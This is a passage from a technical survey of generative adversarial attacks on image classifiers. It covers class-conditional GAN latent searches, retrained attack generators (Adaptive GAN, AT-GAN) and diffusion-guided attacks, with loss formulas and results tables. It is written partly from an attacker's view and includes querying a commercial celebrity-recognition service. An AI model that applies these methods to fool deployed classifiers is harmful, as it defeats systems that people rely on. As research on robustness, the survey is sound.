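On CIFAR-100, ADC-GAN lowered intra-FID from 83.06 to 49.24. The plain AC-GAN's training broke down on all three image sets in this comparison, so its scores come from the point in training where it performed best.

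### ReACGAN

Kang, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Rebooting ACGAN*, focused on why training collapses. For one image with features $F(x)$, the class loss changes the class head's weights for class $k$ in proportion to

$$F(x)\,(\mathbf{1}_{y=k} - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}_{y=k}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The update is large when the prediction is wrong and the features are large. Early in training, most predictions are wrong, especially with many classes, and nothing limits the size of the features. The class loss can then overwhelm the source loss, so the discriminator learns to classify images but not to tell real ones from generated ones.

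ReACGAN rescales the features to length 1, which Kang and colleagues found was enough to prevent the early collapse. It also replaces the class loss with one that compares images within a training batch and ignores pairs that are already easy to tell apart.

The change helped most when there were many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, FID (the same measure as intra-FID, but computed over all classes together) fell from 96.04 for an AC-GAN to 27.10 for ReACGAN. A GAN that used no labels scored 76.15, so the ordinary class head made FID worse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, FID fell only from 8.45 to 7.88.

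Hou and colleagues object that ReACGAN doesn't remove the cause of low variety, because its class head still can't distinguish generated images from real ones. Their tests on CIFAR-100 partly support this. The table gives recall for three forms of the real-or-fake loss. Recall is roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover.

| Method | Original GAN loss (practical form) | Wasserstein with gradient penalty | Hinge |
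|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| ReACGAN | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ADC-GAN | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

ReACGAN improved image variety under two of the losses but reduced it under the Wasserstein loss, which Song and colleagues used. An attacker who added ReACGAN's changes to Song and colleagues' model could not expect more varied images. ADC-GAN looks like the safer choice on this evidence, although its own developers made the comparison.

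### What the faults mean for an attacker

An attacker needs images that people assign to the source class. If the generator often produces something else, the attacked classifier may be correct when it gives a different label. Odena and colleagues' ImageNet models would have been a poor basis for an attack, since a standard classifier recognised the intended class in only 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real ones. This may be one reason to attack simpler image sets, and Song and colleagues used only sets with two or ten classes.

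*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) used an AC-GAN to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier. Tsai acknowledged that some of the images were unconvincing and attributed this to the limits of the underlying GAN, not the attack.

If a generator draws only one image per class, an attacker has almost nothing to search. Even a milder loss of variety removes images near the border between two classes, where the victim classifier is probably more likely to make mistakes but people also find the images hardest to label. Because the class head rewards clear examples, it could make errors harder to find but the remaining ones more convincing. Neither Song and colleagues nor Tsai tested this, and both attacks predate ADC-GAN and ReACGAN.

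### Three jobs for the class head

One use of the class head is to keep an image in its source class. For this, Song and colleagues can add the term

$$-\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

to the loss that guides their search for latent vectors. This penalises images that the class head no longer assigns to the source class. It helps only if the class head and the victim make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test. They gave the term a weight of 100 on SVHN and CelebA but 0 on MNIST, where the class head therefore played no part in the search and had done its work during training.

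The class head can also help train a label-controlled generator, which the attacker then retrains to fool the victim model. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) treats the label given to the generator as each image's true class, an assumption that needs checking. A plain conditional GAN can also provide a label-controlled generator. Tsai used one for MNIST and an AC-GAN for CIFAR-10.

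*AI-GAN*, which perturbs existing images, instead trains its generator to fool the class head as well as the victim. The class head learns to give the perturbed images their true class $y$, while the generator learns to make both classifiers output the target class $t$. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*, a longer account of the method, describes the loss as based on AC-GAN. However, an ordinary AC-GAN trains the generator and class head together to make the intended class easy to recognise, whereas AI-GAN trains them against each other on the class. The class head therefore doesn't reward the generator for keeping an image in its source class, so AI-GAN, like AdvGAN, relies on a small perturbation for that.

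## Searching a trained AC-GAN for images the victim misreads as the target class

Song and colleagues searched the images that a trained AC-GAN can generate for ones that people assign to the source class but the victim assigns to the target class. AdvGAN, by contrast, perturbs existing images.

In their stop sign example, an attacker limited to perturbations might put stickers on an existing sign. Without that limit, the attacker could make a new sign, perhaps smaller or in another typeface, that people still recognize as a stop sign but a classifier mislabels.

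### The formal definition

Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and $o(x)$ the class that people give to image $x$. The set of unrestricted adversarial examples is

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

A targeted attack looks for members of $\mathcal{A}_u$ with $o(x) = y_{\text{source}}$ and $f(x) = t$.

$o(x)$ depends on human judgement, so no formula gives it, and the attack uses the AC-GAN as a substitute. Given the label $y$, an ideal generator would produce only realistic images of class $y$, and could produce all of them. The attacker would then only need to find latent vectors whose images the victim misclassifies. Real generators sometimes produce the wrong class or an unrecognisable image, so people must still label the images to confirm the results.

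### The three parts of the loss

The generator, the class head and the victim all stay fixed during the attack. Only the latent vector $z$ changes, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_0$ pulls the victim's output towards the target class. With $p_f(t \mid x)$ as the victim's probability for class $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log p_f(t \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

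If the victim's probability for the target rises from 0.1% to 50%, $\mathcal{L}_0$ falls from 6.9 to 0.7.

The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps $z$ near its random starting point $z^0$. For a latent vector of $k$ numbers and a small margin $\eta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \eta, \ 0\big)$$

Each number can move by up to $\eta$ from its starting value without adding to the loss, but moving further increases it. This penalty is meant to make different starting points give different images of the source class. Without it, the search might end at the same image every time.

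The margin was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on SVHN, which is small for numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The search can still exceed the margin when the victim is hard to fool. With the MNIST weight of 50, moving every number 0.1 past the margin adds 5 to the loss, which is less than the 6.2 reduction in the example above.

The term $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the class-head penalty described above, which helps keep the image in its source class. Its weight was zero in the MNIST searches, where only the generator's label input and the pull towards the starting point helped keep the image in that class.

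### The search loop

1. Draw a random starting point $z^0$ and set $z = z^0$.
2. Generate an image with the source label, compute the loss, and adjust $z$ to lower it. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment.
3. If the victim assigns the final image to the target class, keep it. Otherwise, discard it and return to step 1.

The gradient for step 2 passes through both the victim and the generator, so the attack needs white-box access for every new image.

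A second version of the attack adds a small perturbation to the generated image:

$$G(z, y_{\text{source}}) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an array the size of the image, and the search adjusts it together with $z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Song and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA, which are the usual bounds for perturbation attacks. They also pointed out that if $G$ returns a fixed test image, the search adjusts only the perturbation, and the attack resembles older ones such as FGSM or PGD.

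Making the attack untargeted takes one change. The term $\mathcal{L}_0$ becomes

$$-\max_{y \neq y_{\text{source}}} \log p_f(y \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The maximum selects the wrong class to which the victim currently assigns the highest probability. The search then moves toward that class, and can switch to another as the image changes.

### Targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

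The targeted tests used three adversarially trained victims: Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a ResNet for SVHN, and a ResNet for CelebA. Song and colleagues made 100 images for every pair of different source and target classes. Ten digits form 90 such pairs, so MNIST and SVHN each had 9,000 images.

Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as its true class. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. An attack succeeded if the majority chose the source class.

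| Victim | Accuracy on original images | Success without noise | Success with noise | PGD success (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 10.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96.3% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 59.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 97.3% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 20.5% |

The loop discards every image that the victim does not assign to the target class, so workers saw only images that had already fooled it. The success rates therefore measure how often people still saw the source class in those images, not how easily the victim was fooled. On MNIST, people saw the source digit in 85.2% of them. A more robust victim might require many more restarts without lowering this figure, and the paper does not report the number of restarts.

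PGD's success rate differs in that it measures how often the victim misclassifies images whose true class is assumed. Song and colleagues warned against comparing the two rates directly because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small perturbations. PGD also has to start from the images it is given, while the latent search can switch from a difficult starting point to another.

The labels seem fairly reliable. In a check on ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time. The adversarial images were harder to read, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them. Workers did not label ordinary AC-GAN images for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from the search and how many from the bad digits the generator sometimes produces anyway.

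The results also give little information about the class head. Success was about the same on MNIST, where $\mathcal{L}_2$ had no weight, as on SVHN, where its weight was 100. The search can evidently work without the term, but only comparing runs with and without it on the same image set could show whether it helps. CelebA has only two classes, so its result cannot show whether the attack can reach a particular wrong class.

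The attacker also had more data than the victim. The AC-GANs trained on every available image, including the test sets, while the victims used only the training sets. For SVHN, the AC-GAN had about 630,000 images and the victim had 73,257. Song and colleagues assumed that attackers can collect many images, which is often reasonable. But the generator may have learned from kinds of images missing from the victim's training data, and an attacker with only that data might do worse.

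### Untargeted attacks on certified defences

Song and colleagues also attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. These attacks were untargeted because the certificates rule out errors towards any class. For each classifier, they made 1,000 images per digit without added noise, and all of them fooled it. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 88.8% of those made for Kolter and Wong's.

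The certificates limit any perturbation attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to success rates of 35.0% and 5.8% respectively. The latent search far exceeded both limits. As Song and colleagues acknowledged, this did not break either defence, because a newly generated digit need not be within 0.1 of any certified image.

The attack's success rate varied widely by digit. Against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, it was 96.8% for images meant as an 8 but only 48.3% for images meant as a 1. Most of the supposed 1s that fooled the classifier no longer looked like a 1 to people. A likely reason is that a 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it without turning it into something else.

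PGD can also fool the certified classifiers if allowed larger perturbations. Its success rate was 86.0% against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier with $\varepsilon = 0.31$, and 83.5% against Kolter and Wong's with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The case for the AC-GAN attack therefore depends on its images looking better. To test this, Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a random real digit and asked people which one was synthetic.

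| Classifier attacked | PGD images correctly identified | AC-GAN images correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The AC-GAN images were harder to spot than PGD images made with large perturbations, but people still identified more than three-quarters of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People can therefore correctly recognize an image's class and still tell that it isn't real, which matters if an attacker has to get past a human inspector.

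### Transfer to other classifiers

To test transfer, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images made against Mądry and colleagues' network, kept only those that people had assigned to the source class, and ran other classifiers on them. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Attack without noise | Attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
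| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' certified classifier | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong's certified classifier | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Although the original attack was targeted, any wrong answer counted as an error here. The table therefore does not show whether the other classifiers chose the attacker's target class.

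Without noise, the images transferred poorly to the three classifiers without a certificate. The network in the first row has the same architecture as the original victim, yet it classified 95.1% of the images correctly. The latent search seems to have found mistakes specific to one trained network rather than digits that are hard for classifiers in general.

Adding noise usually increased transfer, most of all against Kolter and Wong's classifier. But this noise is an ordinary perturbation of up to 0.3, three times the size the certificate covers, so the AC-GAN may have contributed little to the extra errors. The certified classifiers also made many errors without noise, but they may classify generated digits poorly in general. A test on ordinary AC-GAN images could have checked this.

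### Why such images might exist

Song and colleagues adapted the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues had used for pixels, in which many tiny changes add up to a large change in a classifier's score. They considered a victim with two classes and a perfect generator. Suppose the victim's score for a generated image is roughly linear in the latent vector:

$$s(G(z, y)) \approx w^\top z + b$$

If the weights have an average size of about 1, moving each of the $k$ latent numbers by $\eta$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about $\eta k$. When $k$ is large, this can be enough to change the victim's answer, which is then wrong because the perfect generator still produces an image of class $y$.

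The argument makes such images plausible, but its assumptions are strong. A latent vector has far fewer dimensions than an image, so there are fewer changes to add up. Assuming that the generator and classifier together are linear is also a stronger assumption than assuming that the classifier alone is. Finally, the argument assumes a perfect generator, which would always preserve the source class, but about 15% of the MNIST images lost it.

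A separate argument deals with imperfect generators. When the victim disagrees with the label given to the generator, either network could be at fault. Proposition 1 in the paper is meant to explain why the victim is the more likely culprit. It concerns a matrix $W$ with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs, whose random entries are independent and no larger than $K$ in size. If no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average change in the outputs satisfies

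$$\frac{1}{b} \max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|W \Delta x\|_1 \ \leq \ 4 \varepsilon K \sqrt{\frac{a \, (a \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{b}} + \varepsilon K a$$

The bound is low for a function with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator that turns a short latent vector into hundreds of pixels, and high for one with many inputs and few outputs, such as a classifier that turns those pixels into ten scores. Song and colleagues concluded that a small change to $z$ is more likely to disrupt the classifier's output than the generator's.

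They did not prove that this carries over from random matrices to neural networks, and the weights of a trained network are not independent. The proposition's bound is also higher than a simpler one that always holds. No entry of $W$ exceeds $K$ and no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so no output can change by more than $\varepsilon K a$, regardless of the number of outputs.

Having fewer inputs still lowers the limit on how much a model's output can change. This is consistent with the generator being robust, but a high limit for the classifier does not show that its output changes that much. The human labels are much better evidence that the error is usually the victim's.

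### Searching other GANs

The search needs a generator that passes gradients back to its latent vector and some way to tell what the generated images show, so it can use generators other than an AC-GAN.

*Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* by Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) attacked object detectors, which find and label objects within a larger scene. The attack searched existing GANs, including one that generates logos, for images that a traffic-sign detector would label as a chosen type of sign. It needed no class head because any traffic sign detected in a logo is an error.

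Kotuliak and colleagues also controlled the latent vector differently. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the numbers in $z$ and added a penalty proportional to

$$\log \frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, as in the distribution the GAN trained on. Song and colleagues' attack keeps each number in $z$ near its starting value, whereas here $z$ can move anywhere as long as its numbers together look like an ordinary random draw. A search that didn't succeed within 2,000 steps counted as a failure, so the success rate reflects how hard the detector was to fool.

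StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces detailed, high-resolution faces, made the search practical for larger images. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) used it to attack face classifiers using only the top label they output. The method, Latent-HSJA, uses an encoder to find latent vectors for a photograph of the source person and one of the target person. It then moves the target's latent vector towards the source's, querying the victim to check that it still outputs the target identity.

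The attack again always succeeds, this time because it starts from an image already in the target class and never leaves that class. It is therefore judged by how close the final face comes to the source. Na and colleagues compared Latent-HSJA with the same attack run directly on pixels against a male-or-female classifier, using a similarity score for which higher is better.

| Queries | Latent-HSJA | Pixel attack |
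|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.769 | 0.546 |
| 5,000 | 0.821 | 0.780 |
| 20,000 | 0.828 | 0.886 |

The latent search did better with few queries but worse with many, perhaps because the generator cannot make the finest adjustments. The comparison also slightly favours the latent search, because Na and colleagues compared its final image with StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source photograph rather than with the photograph itself. The scores therefore omit any reconstruction error.

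The method also worked in targeted attacks on a classifier that identifies 307 people and on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. At the quoted price of 0.1 cents per query, 20,000 queries to Clarifai would cost $20.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs in this research, and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes the AC-GAN search as early work. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image appears. According to *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), researchers switched because diffusion models produce better images and because there is a theoretical basis for steering them while they generate. GAN images often deteriorate when an attacker interferes with generation.

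AdvDiff, an attack by Dai, Liang and Xiao, shows how the steering works. In its simplest form, each step moves the noisy image $x$ in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y_{\text{source}}) + s \, \nabla_x \log p_f(t \mid x)$$

The first part comes from the diffusion model and leads to realistic images of the source class, as the generator does in the AC-GAN attack. The second part comes from the victim and raises the victim's probability for the target class, as $\mathcal{L}_0$ does. The constant $s$ sets the strength of the attack. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats this kind of guidance as a separate family of attacks.

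Huang and Tang (2025) used *ScoreAdv*, one member of the family, for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. It also searches for a better starting point. After generating an image, it adds the noise back, shifts the result in the direction that raises the victim's probability for the target class, and generates again. It does this for three rounds, so the starting noise plays much the same role as $z$ in the AC-GAN search.

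ScoreAdv succeeded on 97.6% of images against a ResNet-50 and 88.7% against ViT-B, a transformer-based classifier. The images made against the ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 51.2% against nine other classifiers, compared with 23.8% for PGD. These victims are more demanding than MNIST networks in one respect, because they sort full-size photographs into 1,000 classes, but they had no adversarial training. Huang and Tang assessed image quality with automatic measures, so unlike Song and colleagues' success rates, theirs do not depend on people still seeing the source class.

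Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff-style guidance often yields little more than a perturbation attack, because the guided image looks almost the same as the unguided one and the difference between them acts like an ordinary small perturbation. Their attack, NatADiff, adds visible features of the target class. To make a burger that a classifier labels as a banana, it combines the prompts "burger" and "banana and burger", with most of the weight on "burger". It also averages the victim's outputs over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens the effect of tiny perturbations.

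Results against a simple defence support their argument. The defence averages the victim's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of an image, which disrupts small perturbations. The table gives the share of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The AdvDiff-style and NatADiff images had random target classes, but any wrong label counted as a success.

| Attack | No defence | With transformed copies |
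|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% |
| AdvDiff-style guidance | 99.6% | 35.2% |
| NatADiff | 96.9% | 85.7% |

The test suits NatADiff, which already used transformed copies to make its images. But that does not explain why AdvDiff-style guidance, like PGD, lost so much of its success.

NatADiff's images also transferred better. Those made against the ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 55.3% of the time, compared with 31.4% for AdvDiff-style guidance. The classifiers' error rates on clean photographs averaged 5.7%, but unattacked diffusion images would be a fairer baseline, since classifiers may misclassify some of those too. NatADiff takes 103 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 for PGD.

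Because NatADiff uses features from the target class, it may produce an image that actually shows that class. In a study where 22 people each saw 60 images from easily recognised classes, participants reported the source class 91% of the time, the target class 7% and neither 2%. The 91% is better than the AC-GAN's 85% on digits, but the tasks differ: Song and colleagues' workers had to choose among all ten digits, while Collins and colleagues offered only the source class, the target class or neither. An ImageNet picture can also contain two objects. If a burger appears next to something banana-like, the answer "banana" may be questionable rather than clearly wrong.

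All these diffusion attacks need gradients from the victim or from a surrogate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses queries to the victim instead. The attack partly turns a photograph into noise, then uses the victim's output probabilities to adjust the image as the diffusion model restores it. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of 11 ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best surrogate-based attack tested.

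On a ResNet-50, it also outperformed Latent-HSJA even when Latent-HSJA had ten times as many queries, although Latent-HSJA uses only the victim's top label, not the probabilities. The attack is untargeted. One version steers towards a particular wrong class, but at each step that is whichever class the victim currently ranks second, so the attacker can't choose the final label.

Better generators have not made the images pass as real. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real photographs and images from six unrestricted attacks, three of them based on diffusion models. Ratings ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and an attack passed if its average was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. None passed. The closest, a diffusion attack called AdvPP, averaged −0.52 against 0.59 for real photographs and fooled the victim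 on only 8.1% of images. The victim was adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible changes.

The study also casts doubt on automatic measures of image quality. Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours photographs, got the worst rating from people but the best overall score from the automatic measures. Human raters therefore need to confirm rankings like the one in Huang and Tang's paper.

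Fazlija and colleagues add that earlier human studies, including Song and colleagues', gave no statistically significant evidence about whether people notice the attack. This criticism applies to the AC-GAN realism test, which reports percentages but not the number of judgements. It applies less to the class labels, because five workers labelled each of thousands of images. *SCOOTER* covers only altered photographs, so it doesn't show how convincing people would find images that NatADiff or an AC-GAN makes from scratch.

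## Retraining a class-conditional generator to produce targeted errors

Song and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and search for a new latent vector for every image. An attacker can instead change the generator's weights so that most random latent vectors produce an image that fools the victim. The heavy computation then happens once, during training, and each new image takes a single forward pass. Like AdvGAN, these attacks are semi-white-box.

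### Adaptive GAN

Tsai's Adaptive GAN connects a class-conditional GAN to the victim classifier. The generator takes a latent vector $z$, the source class $y$ and the target class $t$, and outputs an image $x'$. The discriminator judges the image as in an ordinary class-conditional GAN. The victim, whose weights stay frozen, also classifies the image, and an attack loss measures how far its output is from $t$. The generator learns from both:

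$$\min_G \max_D \ L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D) + \alpha L_{\text{attack}}(G)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the attack. AdvGAN combines its losses in a similar way, but its generator perturbs an existing image, and its loss penalizes large perturbations. Adaptive GAN generates the whole image, so there is no original to stay close to, and only the GAN loss keeps the image in its source class.

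### The masked loss

The obvious attack loss is the average cross-entropy $J$ between the victim's output and the target class. Tsai found that this made the generator concentrate too much on the attack, and that the images ended up with a strange shape somewhere between the two classes. The masked loss counts only the images that have not yet fooled the victim:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq t] \; J(f(x'_i), t)$$

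The mask $\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq t]$ is 1 if the victim gives any label except $t$, and 0 once it outputs $t$.

Suppose the generator draws two 1s with "2" as the target. The victim gives the first a 10% probability of being a 2 and labels it "1". It gives the second a 60% probability and labels it "2". The plain loss is 2.30 for the first image and 0.51 for the second, so training keeps changing the generator's output for both. The masked loss is still 2.30 for the first but 0 for the second, because the victim already labels it "2".

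Tsai compared samples of 1s and 7s that were meant to be classified as 2s. With the plain loss, the digits grew spots at the top and bottom that made them look more like a 2. This is probably because the victim has learned the features of a real 2, so drawing them is the surest way to raise its confidence towards 100%, even though a slight distortion may be enough to change its prediction. With the mask, that extra confidence doesn't lower the loss, and the digits in Tsai's samples kept their shape.

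The only evidence for the mask is this one set of sample images, and Tsai gave no count of how many digits people could still read. The mask also leaves the examples fragile, as AdvGAN's margin loss does with $\kappa = 0$. Tsai suggested a softer version that reduces the weight of successful images instead of setting it to zero, but did not report testing it.

### Retraining an existing generator

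An attacker does not have to train Adaptive GAN from scratch. Tsai also took a fully trained class-conditional GAN, added the attack loss and continued training for a few epochs (passes through the training data). Small changes to the pixels are enough to change the victim model's prediction, so the generator needs little retraining and keeps most of its ability to generate images of each class.

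Retraining also allows a rough check that a generated image still shows its source class. Given the same latent vector and label, the original and retrained generators should produce nearly the same image, so the original generator's image shows what the retrained generator's image should depict. Tsai made this comparison for CIFAR-10, where training a GAN from scratch takes longer, but only by displaying pairs of images.

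### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

The attacked models were the adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues' public challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares Adaptive GAN with PGD, the strongest gradient attack that Tsai listed for each network.

| Victim | Type of GAN | Adaptive GAN | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge network | Conditional GAN | 64.20% | 10.38% |
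| CIFAR-10 challenge network | AC-GAN | 61.90% | 52.94% |

Only the CIFAR-10 attack used an AC-GAN, so the larger advantage, on MNIST, owes nothing to a class head.

The comparison favours Adaptive GAN, as Tsai acknowledged, because PGD had to obey the contest's limit on perturbation size and Adaptive GAN had no limit. Success may also be defined differently in the two columns. Tsai calculated the PGD figures from the victim's accuracy, so any wrong label counted as a success, but did not state whether Adaptive GAN's images had to receive the target label.

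Tsai reported no human labelling of the generated images, so some of the victim's apparent errors may be correct answers. Tsai acknowledged that some of the CIFAR-10 images were unconvincing, and the paper gives no error rate for the generator before retraining. The only indirect evidence of that rate is that two epochs of retraining lowered the victim's accuracy by 12%. Part of the 61.90% may therefore come from poor images that the victim would have misclassified without any attack.

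The MNIST figure is also uncertain. *Adaptive GAN* (Tsai, 2018), a master's thesis that describes the same method, reports 99.90% instead of 64.20%. It gives the same figures for the other attacks and does not explain the change. Longer training or a larger $\alpha$ could raise the success rate this much, but either might also produce more digits that no longer show the source class.

In the thesis, Tsai also attacked a traffic-sign classifier by retraining a CIFAR-10 generator to produce animals and vehicles that the classifier would mistake for signs. The thesis shows a horse and a car that the classifier labelled as a "watch for pedestrians" sign. The source class is not among the classifier's classes, so a sign label is still an error if the picture drifts from a horse towards a deer. The attacker can therefore tolerate a less reliable generator. The thesis gives no success rate for this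 attack.

### A separate generator for each target

Tsai's description leaves it unclear whether one generator can handle every target class. The generator takes $t$ as an input, which would let an attacker choose the target for each image if training mixed all ten targets. But Tsai also says a clear downside of Adaptive GAN is that it needs several rounds of training for different targets, and the formula for the full objective omits $t$ from the generator's inputs. These accounts are compatible if each generator was trained for only one target, in which case $t$ never varied during training and had no practical use.

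A grid of MNIST images covers every combination of source and target class, but either a single generator or a separate one for each target could have produced it. It is safer to assume that Adaptive GAN, like AdvGAN, needs a new generator for each target, with short retraining to reduce the computation. The attacker must also retrain whenever the defender changes the victim model.

### Balancing realism and attack

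The masked loss deals with one symptom of a more general conflict between generating realistic images and fooling the victim. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, from a team at the University of Oxford, measured that conflict directly. At each training step, the team computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the GAN loss and the attack loss. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

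When training started from random weights, the cosine fell towards −1, so each step that made the images more deceptive also tended to make them less realistic. The conflict was much weaker when the GAN could already generate realistic images. This is another reason for Tsai's short retraining, besides saving time. Adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost any image, so a generator that starts with realistic images probably has adversarial ones nearby.

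The Oxford team also replaced the sum of the two losses with a product. Let $m$ be the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, as in AdvGAN's margin loss. With the settings used in the experiments, the loss for one image is

$$s(L_{\text{GAN}}) \cdot s(m), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \leq 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{if } l > 0 \end{cases}$$

If the target's logit is 3 below the highest, $s(m)$ is 5. It falls to 2 when the two logits are equal and to 1.05 when the target leads by 3. Beyond that, it can fall by at most another 0.05, so training barely pushes the generator to make the victim more confident. The function reduces this pressure gradually, whereas Tsai's mask removes it abruptly. The function also applies to the GAN loss, so an image that already looks realistic enough has less influence on that loss too.

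Even so, the share of images that fooled the victim tended to rise quickly to almost 100%, while the images became noticeably unrealistic. The team therefore used the combined loss in only about one in ten training steps, chosen at random, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest. Using the combined loss in more steps fools the victim more often but makes the images less realistic.

Their MNIST discriminator combined a conditional GAN's realism score with a class head. The team retrained the generator for each of the ten target digits, and once more for an untargeted attack. They attacked Kolter and Wong's certified classifier. For each pair of source and target digits, the generator ran until it had made 200 images that the classifier assigned to the target, or until 100 seconds had passed. It made no images of a 0 that the classifier labeled as a 1.

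Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the images, giving 100 judgements for each pair. The table covers only images that the victim had classified as the target class, and shows the share that workers assigned to the source class.

| Attack | Original generator | Retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 58% | 80% |
| Untargeted | 66% | 80% |

The column for the original generator shows why human labels are necessary. When an ordinary GAN generates a digit that the victim assigns to a given wrong class, people disagree with the intended label about 42% of the time, so many of the victim's apparent errors are actually the generator's. Retraining reduces the problem, but the workers still judged that about one image in five no longer showed its source class. Tsai's success rates include no correction for this.

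Retraining gave similar quality to the latent search. Song and colleagues' untargeted success rate against the same classifier was 88.8%, somewhat higher than the 80% here. When people saw a generated digit beside a real one, they mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, against 21.8% for the latent search. The main gain was speed. The team estimated that one pass through the generator was 400 to 2,000 times as efficient as a latent search, not counting the retraining.

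### AT-GAN

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and Hopcroft, 2019) removed the discriminator from the retraining. The name is short for "Adversarial Transferring on Generative Adversarial Nets". "Transferring" here means changing the generator's purpose, not using an example against a second model.

The first stage trains a Wasserstein AC-GAN in the ordinary way, with a class head that learns only from real images. The second stage makes a copy of the generator, $G_{\text{attack}}$, and retrains it while the original, $G_{\text{original}}$, stays fixed. The class head and discriminator play no part in this stage. The loss is

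$$L = \alpha L_a + \beta L_d$$

The attack loss $L_a$ is the cross-entropy between the victim's output for $G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)$ and the target class. The distance loss compares the images that the two generators draw from the same latent vector and label:

$$L_d = \| G_{\text{original}}(z, y) + P - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y) \|_2$$

Here $P$ is a small amount of random noise, which Wang and colleagues added to smooth the images. If $G_{\text{original}}$ generates a good 3, $L_d$ penalises $G_{\text{attack}}$ for deviating from that image, so the attack image should remain a 3. AT-GAN is close to a perturbation attack on generated images, but it penalises large changes instead of strictly limiting their size.

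AT-GAN can target a chosen class. Wang and colleagues write the target as a function of the source class, so a generator might produce 3s that the classifier labels as 7s and 4s that it labels as 1s. They also use the inverse of this function, which exists only if no two source classes share a target. This suggests that each generator learns one fixed target for each source class. The appendix shows images for many combinations of source and target, but the paper does not give the number of generators that produced them.

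The untargeted version replaces the named target with the wrong class that has the highest logit. The paper defines a success rate for each version but does not specify which one its tables use. The tables also include FGSM and PGD, and the paper gives untargeted formulas for both, so the results probably count any wrong label as a success.
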